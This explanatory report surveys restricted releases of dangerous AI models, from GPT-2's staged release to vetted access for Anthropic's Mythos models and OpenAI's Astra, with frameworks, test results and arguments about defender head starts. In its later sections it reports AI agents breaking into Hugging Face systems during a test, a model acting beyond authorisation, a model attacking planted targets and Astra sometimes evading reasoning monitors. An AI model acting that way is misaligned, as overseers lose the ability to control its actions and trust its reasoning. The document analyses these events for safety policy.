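# Restricted release of dangerous AI models: how vetted access works, the arguments for and against it, and its record

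## What restricted release is and where it came from

In a restricted release, a developer makes an AI model, or some of its capabilities, available only to users it has approved. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the general public. Its reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also had access. OpenAI, Google and the US government have since restricted models too. The practice dates from 2019, when people worried that a model could write believable fake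 news.

### Weights, network access and the range of options

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. The weights are stored in a file that people can copy like any other. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, examine its internals and train it further. A developer can instead keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model through a web page, or let their programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Users receive only the model's answers.

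Restricted release depends on the difference between running a model for users and giving them its weights. A developer that runs the model itself can require users to log in, monitor their requests, block some of them, close accounts, or remove a capability that turns out to be harmful. None of this works once the weights are on someone else's machine. The developer cannot recall the file or see how it is used, and whoever holds it can pass it on or retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. Users can get around controls on network access too, by sharing passwords or, with patience, training an imitation on the model's answers, but the developer can still shut off access to the original model.

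There are several ways to release a model between keeping it secret and offering it as a free download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels, with examples from models of 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even the knowledge that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
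| Gradual or staged | Successive releases, with time between them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own page or app | Midjourney |
| API | Requests from other programs, sometimes with limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

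The staged level fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the other five describe a degree of access. Each stage of GPT-2's release was a full download. Solaiman also treats vetting as a separate choice, since a developer can require approval for a hosted model, an API or a download. Anthropic's form of restricted release is vetted access over a network. Withholding, where nobody outside the developer gets a finished model, belongs in the top row, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fill the bottom two. General availability means only that any ordinary customer can use a model, and its weights may still be secret.

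Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies, had moved towards more closed releases since GPT-2. Her explanation allows for two motives. Powerful models may need more careful handling, and the companies able to build them also have the most to gain from keeping them to themselves.

### GPT-2

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue the text, sometimes coherently for a page or more. Getting a good sample often took a few tries, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media,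 and the mass production of spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It described this decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May, OpenAI decided to widen access in steps, with time between them to watch for harm, and to share the larger versions with selected researchers in the meantime. It had released the version with 124 million weights in February, and followed it with one of 355 million in May and one of 774 million in August. (OpenAI at first counted the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.) Synced (2019), a technology news site, dates the release of the full model to 5 November. OpenAI justified the May release partly on the grounds that many others could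 already train something as good. From the start, it was considering how much its rivals' abilities limited what it could usefully hold back.

Four research organisations received the full model early. Cornell University studied how easily its text fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could still recognise the model's output after someone had retrained the model on a specialised subject. OpenAI also published a model legal agreement so that other laboratories could set up similar sharing. This sharing arrangement resembles the vetted partnerships of 2026 more than the release timetable does.

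The partners found grounds for worry. In one Cornell test, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a human had selected some of the samples. Middlebury's researchers retrained the model on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got usable synthetic propaganda. But the model's size mattered less than OpenAI had expected. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the full model. It also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, documentation or actual instances.

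That last finding is hard to interpret. Outsiders had only the smaller versions for nearly all of the nine months, so the lack of evidence of misuse might mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the staging worked, or that misuse went undetected. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but three months earlier the company had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9%. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

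The restriction did not stop others from building the model. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that training it in a month on rented processors would cost about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Some teams, including the company Hugging Face and the makers of a similar model called Grover, had also adopted staged release.

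Then two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the dataset from web links that Reddit users had voted up, and trained a model the same size as OpenAI's for about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, reported that it scored similarly to the original on most tests of prediction, and they published the weights before OpenAI had released its own. They argued that delaying release assumes that a model is hard to copy, and that this one was easy to copy. The delay lasted some months, partly because several groups that could have ended it chose not to.

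Many researchers disliked OpenAI's approach. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported at the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a more careful criticism. It objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, which led to headlines about a robot apocalypse, and had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a proper assessment. EFF also attacked the comparison OpenAI had used to justify itself, which was with computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF argued that fake news has no maker who can issue a fix, and that OpenAI had given no date for ending the secrecy.

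The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published a defence of the decision, arguing that developers should get into the habit of considering misuse before they publish. Howard was undecided. He thought the extra time was worth having, since people do not prepare for a threat until they see it. But he most feared a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000, while the volunteers and small organisations who might build defences could not. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, returned to the episode and recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill may fear losing access after publishing something unflattering.

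### Structured access

OpenAI gave approved users access to GPT-3, its next model, through a web page and an API instead of offering it as a download. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, based a general theory on this example in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that a file of weights is a tool as well as a piece of information, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. In his view, the debate after GPT-2 had wrongly focused on which information a laboratory should publish and which it should conceal.

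Shevlane argues against the older approach on the grounds that model weights contain know-how, which cannot be divided into parts to share and parts to keep private, as medical records or a count of warheads can. The recipient either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything, and in his view no point in between allows only the good uses. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that tended to produce offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it generate text. Users who wanted to run it either gave up or found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies.

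GPT-2's release also fails this standard. OpenAI restricted the release by model size, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including useful work. Anyone who downloaded one could also retrain it. Shevlane therefore classed the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. They can be technical, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, or procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses can leave the medical knowledge in and turn away customers who want a diagnosis. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 permitted extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and required a case-by-case decision for writing social media posts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining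 the model without its restrictions or building a copy that never had them. Shevlane described technical methods for protecting a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting its weights, but considered that approach difficult. Keeping the model on the developer's servers is much simpler.

The obvious objection to restricted release is that the developer decides who may use a powerful technology and has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane accepted this danger and proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. He doubted that giving everyone the model file would spread power as widely as its advocates suppose, because users would be free to do as they liked with the model but would gain no say over what others did with it. A harder problem, which he mentioned only in passing, is that commercial motives partly shaped the GPT-3 arrangement.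 Outsiders can't easily tell whether an API protects the public or a product, and the later record of restricted release has not made this easier.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta instead vetted people and then gave them the weights. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply, and Meta sent the weights to those it approved, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they spread from there, leaving Meta with no practical way to get them back.

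Shevlane had described this weakness a year earlier: a developer who gives information to a chosen group has no guarantee that the group will keep it. Solaiman, writing in the month of LLaMA's announcement, called vetted downloads technically unreliable for the same reason, though she thought they still created some barrier. She had a recent example in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through its own servers in 2022, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after twelve days. That leak only brought forward a release that Stability AI had already planned, whereas Meta lost control over who used its models and for what. The vetted partners of 2026, by contrast, use Mythos Preview over a network and do not hold its weights.

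### How people find, report and fix software flaws

Most of the restrictions of 2026 concern computer security, a field with a long-standing custom for handling dangerous knowledge. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. To exploit a vulnerability is to turn it into a working attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who have installed it.

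If an attacker and a defender start looking for the same software flaw on the same day, the attacker will usually finish first, because the attacker has less to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps each must take. An attacker finds the flaw, builds an exploit and uses it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and then wait for users to install it, which is often the slowest step.

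Coordinated disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure, gives defenders time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Whoever discovers the flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and stays silent while they prepare a patch. The silence commonly lasts no more than 90 days, with a possible extension of 30, which gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. Landolt and colleagues name three conditions for this to work: attackers must not already know of the flaw, the patch must arrive before anyone else discovers the flaw independently, and working out the flaw from the published patch must take attackers long enough for users to install it. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, most visibly the last, because the time attackers need has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

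When the custom fails altogether, the result is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting when it becomes public. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw the software's developers did not know about, so its claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days does not mean criminals were using them.

One of those flaws, which Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, they issued a patch on 25 March 2026, and Anthropic made the discovery public on 7 April. The software developer Simon Willison then looked up the change in OpenBSD's public code. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) reported finding a three-week-old check on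 malformed network packets among lines written 27 years earlier. For many of the flaws that still lacked a patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The flaw can't be worked out from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

The announcement also revived the complaint about publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and found elements of a publicity stunt in both, but allowed that the caution might be justified. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build excitement. He still believed Anthropic, largely because people with no stake in the company were describing the same change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on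 the Linux kernel, and Daniel Stenberg of the download tool curl both said that after months of worthless AI-written bug reports, they were now receiving many good ones.

EFF's old objection is also somewhat weaker here. A maintainer can fix a flaw in OpenBSD, and once the fix has spread there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. However, Anthropic set no date for opening Mythos Preview to everyone and made any wider release of models like it depend on better safeguards. The custom of disclosure therefore explains how Anthropic treats each flaw much better than it explains how Anthropic treats the model.

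### Anthropic's restricted releases of 2026

The table draws on Anthropic's announcement and its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The June date comes from mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models. The September date comes from the same site's guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, and refers to the public version released alongside Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program is a trusted-access programme, a standing scheme through which users apply for capabilities that the developer blocks for the public.

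| Model | Date in 2026 | Who got access | When access widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | Before Mythos 5 appeared: about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small group of vetted partners | After an interruption under US export controls, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations |
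| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | A small set of vetted organisations | 6 October: security professionals could apply through the expanded Cyber Verification Program |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | After 6 October | Vetted security teams and life scientists, by application | No wider access announced |

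## How a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for the public

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written policy on dangerous models, which covers a few abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For these abilities, each company sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or limit release. At both companies, staff test what a new model can do, compare the results with the thresholds, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and choose who gets the model. The policies leave a lot to judgement at every step, and Anthropic's had no threshold for the ability that led it to restrict Mythos Preview.

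### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

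OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals, and it gives that version the best available tools. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It treats every result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to use the same model.

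The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can weigh all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how someone could cause the harm, which safeguards would prevent it, and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends release, further testing or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

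Giving the model only to people OpenAI trusts is one of the safeguards the group can consider. Others are training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use closely enough to stop an attacker in time. OpenAI can therefore release a dangerous model to the public if it judges that the other safeguards are enough.

OpenAI sets two levels for each ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates a danger with no precedent. Anthropic sets two comparable levels, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons.

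| Level | What the model can do | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep its existing filters, monitoring and security at least as strong as they are, with exemptions from the filters for trusted users |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
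| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Put strong safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and apply them during development as well as at release |

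OpenAI's levels for biology are close to Anthropic's. High concerns novices making known weapons, and Critical is mainly about experts making new ones. Both companies measure against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, and for CB-2, Anthropic compares against a world with only the AI models of 2023. If they compared each model only to the previous one, each might look just slightly more dangerous, and no release would ever reach the threshold.

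Evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon is less direct than evidence that it can hack. Testers can run a model's exploit on a spare machine and see whether it works. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive knowledge for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, but nobody can responsibly build one to check whether that knowledge works.

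These commitments call for adequate safeguards, but the company decides what is adequate, and none of them obliges it to keep a model from the public. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. It also calls the High threshold for hacking vague, since a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything, and the Critical threshold extremely high. But it considers misuse of hosted models a fairly small danger, because a developer would probably notice small attacks and withdraw the model before large ones followed. That argument is weaker for exploits than for many other outputs, because an attacker who has a working exploit still has it after the model is shut down.

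The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must then disclose the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which carries out the framework, in July 2026, but OpenAI denied this, saying the team remained.

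### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

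Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. The policy still includes two promises to delay a model if necessary, but both apply only to AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, and the second when every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match.

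The policy has four thresholds: CB-1, CB-2, one for automated research, and one for AI systems in sensitive positions that could sabotage the people relying on them. It has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic can change the thresholds. It revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

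Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need approval from both beforehand only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic cuts important information from the public report on a model that has reached the automated-research threshold.

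Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months. They cover all "publicly deployed" models and some "internally deployed" ones. The policy does not say which category includes a model used by about fifty outside organisations, so it is unclear whether the reports must cover a restricted release.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economic study of the model's release, Mosk (2026) attributes its ability to attack software to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

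The most striking result came from Anthropic's test on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mozilla fixed them all in the next version. Anthropic then measured how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn these flaws into working exploits. In the figures Willison quotes, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview partly succeeded in 29 more attempts by gaining control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. This is often a step towards a full exploit.

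This test covered only part of an attacker's work. The models did not have to find the flaws. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, the browser's JavaScript engine running by itself, so they did not have to get past the browser's other defences. Anyone who had updated Firefox was already safe from these exploits. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself.

Mythos Preview also built a web browser attack that combined four flaws and escaped two sandboxes, which are barriers meant to confine a program that has gone wrong. On FreeBSD, an operating system often used for servers, it wrote an exploit that gave complete control to someone on the network who had not logged in. On Linux, it found ways for an ordinary user to become an administrator. Nicholas Carlini, who worked with the model at Anthropic, said it could build an attack from three, four or sometimes five flaws that were of little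 use separately. Maintainers therefore take a greater risk than before when they put off fixing minor flaws.

The age of some flaws also mattered. If even OpenBSD's developers overlooked a flaw for 27 years, ordinary software probably contains many more, and an attacker with the same model could look for them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a prepared system to find hidden text. A year earlier, no model could solve these exercises.

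Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders or trying to shut them out. The result therefore shows that the model could sometimes take over an unguarded network, but not how it would fare against a company with a good security team. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was much smaller than in the Firefox test. Both results can be right because an exploit either works or fails, so a moderate gain in skill can take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often.

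Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but its policy has no threshold for hacking, and no other threshold required the restriction. Version 3.1 of the policy took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement, and Anthropic's list of later changes does not include removing a threshold for hacking. Version 3.1 also stated explicitly that Anthropic might pause development or release even where none of its promises to delay applied, a change Anthropic called a clarification.

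The restriction was therefore Anthropic's choice, and the policy would have allowed a public release as far as hacking was concerned. Because no rule required the restriction, none determines when it should end. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. It has since given another reason for caution, warning on its product page for the Mythos models that people could misuse the models' knowledge of biology to make weapons.

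### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, and its models had been approaching it quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

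OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking this test. In tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

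Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol.

The definition of Critical refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI has published fewer examples than that. It used its judgement to assign the rating, as its framework allows. If the rating was wrong, it was probably too cautious, since a higher rating brings more work and delay.

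The framework's strictest rule committed OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. By then OpenAI had slowed development but not stopped it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models the company intended to release. Some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

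It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI gave the formal Critical rating only after the large run had restarted, in the same announcement in which it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

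That declaration also involved judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. The refusals rely on safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and on stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that the model writes out while it works. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, reported that this monitoring was weaker for Astra, which was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The framework has no fixed standard that an outsider could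 use to check that decision.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its highest level, and offered it to the public, but at first gave its advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. Less than five months earlier, Anthropic, which had no threshold for hacking, had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. Better safeguards may explain part of the difference, but a rating alone clearly does not decide who gets a model. In November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting flaws, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it.

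### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but held it back because of the model's own behaviour. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives the model as an example of those the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

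Vetting customers helps keep a model away from criminals, but it does much less against the danger that the model oversteps its instructions, which can cause harm even when the customer is honest. This danger also begins before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

OpenAI had tested the earlier Astra for such behaviour. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether it would attack those instead of doing the work. Sol, with its safeguards switched off, tried to attack the targets in 56% of tests, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, meaning the one that best followed what people intended. By the end of that month it had shelved the next version, so good results for one model are weak evidence about its successor.

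The *Preparedness Framework* has no High or Critical level for a tendency to exceed instructions. In it, OpenAI treats this tendency as a problem that its safeguards must withstand. A model must now go through one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

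### Marketing, computing capacity and small models

Sceptics suspect that claims of danger are a form of marketing, as some did with GPT-2. Tests by the UK institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), neither of which sells the model, suggest that Mythos Preview's power was real. Mosk reports that CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2 on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. Mozilla, which has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, gave a high severity rating to 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber.

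These results do not settle the question of motive, since a true claim can also be good advertising. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating two days before launching it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and the rating surely helped draw attention. But by its own account, OpenAI also accepted great expense and delay from its new security measures, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its permissions.

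Some also suspect that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. This is plausible for April 2026. A few dozen organisations use far less capacity than the general public, although Anthropic did promise them up to $100 million in usage credits. Government tests can't confirm or rule out a shortage, because they measure what a model can do, and only Anthropic knows how many processors it had to spare. Anthropic could also have restricted the model for both reasons.

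The later models are better evidence that Anthropic vets users for some reason other than a shortage of processors. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can get, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, the guarded version it developed for wider release. A request to one should need about as much computing as a request to the other, yet Anthropic still vets the users of Mythos 5.2.

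If small models that anyone can download find the same bugs as Mythos Preview, restricting Mythos Preview protects very little. But an experimenter who gives a small model the few lines of code that contain a known flaw, and asks what is wrong with them, has already done the hardest part of the search, which is picking out those lines from perhaps millions of others. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program without hints, count their false alarms as well as their discoveries, and check whether they could build working exploits.

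The objection is partly right about finding flaws. Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview, had found the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's own test, and Willison noted in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for such work. But Opus 4.6 could almost never exploit the flaws it found. CAISI's scores show that Mythos Preview was better at exploitation than even the strongest public models, which were large, and Mosk cites independent evaluations in which Chinese models at the time also lagged. In April 2026, the restriction kept attackers from a much better means of building exploits, but it did much less to stop them finding flaws. The advantage was temporary because later models matched Mythos Preview.

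## The argument for giving defenders access first

Restricting Mythos Preview could not keep its abilities away from attackers for good, because other developers were going to build similar models. The main argument for restricting it anyway is that defenders can use the delay to repair software before attackers catch up. It has five premises:

1. The same AI model can help attackers exploit flaws and help defenders fix them.
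2. Attackers will get comparable models before long, whatever one developer does.
3. If both sides get such a model on the same day, attackers will usually finish first.
4. A developer can give the model to defenders without giving it to attackers.
5. With a head start, defenders can fix many flaws, and users can install the fixes, before attackers are able to exploit them.

The conclusion is that the developer should give the model to defenders first and to everyone else later, if this prevents more harm than the delay causes.

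The argument depends heavily on when attackers will get a similar model. If they were never going to get one, the developer could keep its model secret and nobody would need to hurry. If they already had one, restricting release would only hold back the defenders without access. In April, Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and warned that securing the world's software might take years, so a head start of a few months could cover only part of the work.

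Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Anthropic, made the case in more detail on the day of the announcement, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use them to remove bugs before new code ships. In the short term, they thought attackers might gain more if developers released the models carelessly. They compared the arrival of these models with that of fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to protect widely used open-source software.

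This comparison supports the long-term optimism better than it supports restricting access. Anyone can download AFL, a well-known fuzzer, and by this account defenders still benefited more than attackers. But a fuzzer only finds inputs that crash a program. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a crash may be no use to an attacker, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-protected target. Turning a crash into an exploit that worked against such a target took rare skill, so attacks stayed expensive. In 2024, a broker was reportedly offering $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways to break into an iPhone.

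Mythos Preview can do much of this skilled work itself. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit by morning. This is a better reason than the history of fuzzers to think the short term could be dangerous.

### A race to one flaw

A made-up example can illustrate the effect of a head start. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. In each round, each side attempts one step, with a fixed chance of success. A side that fails tries the step again in the next round. Shipping is the exception and always succeeds on the first try.

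A step with a chance of 0.5 takes two rounds on average, and a step with a chance of 0.2 takes five. (The average is 1 divided by the chance.) Adding up the steps gives these times:

| Chance of success per round | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 4 rounds | 7 rounds |
| 0.2 for both | 10 rounds | 16 rounds |
| 0.5 for the defender, 0.2 for the attacker | 10 rounds | 7 rounds |

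When both sides have equal tools, the attacker finishes first on average, whether the tools are good or bad, so the defender needs better tools to finish first.

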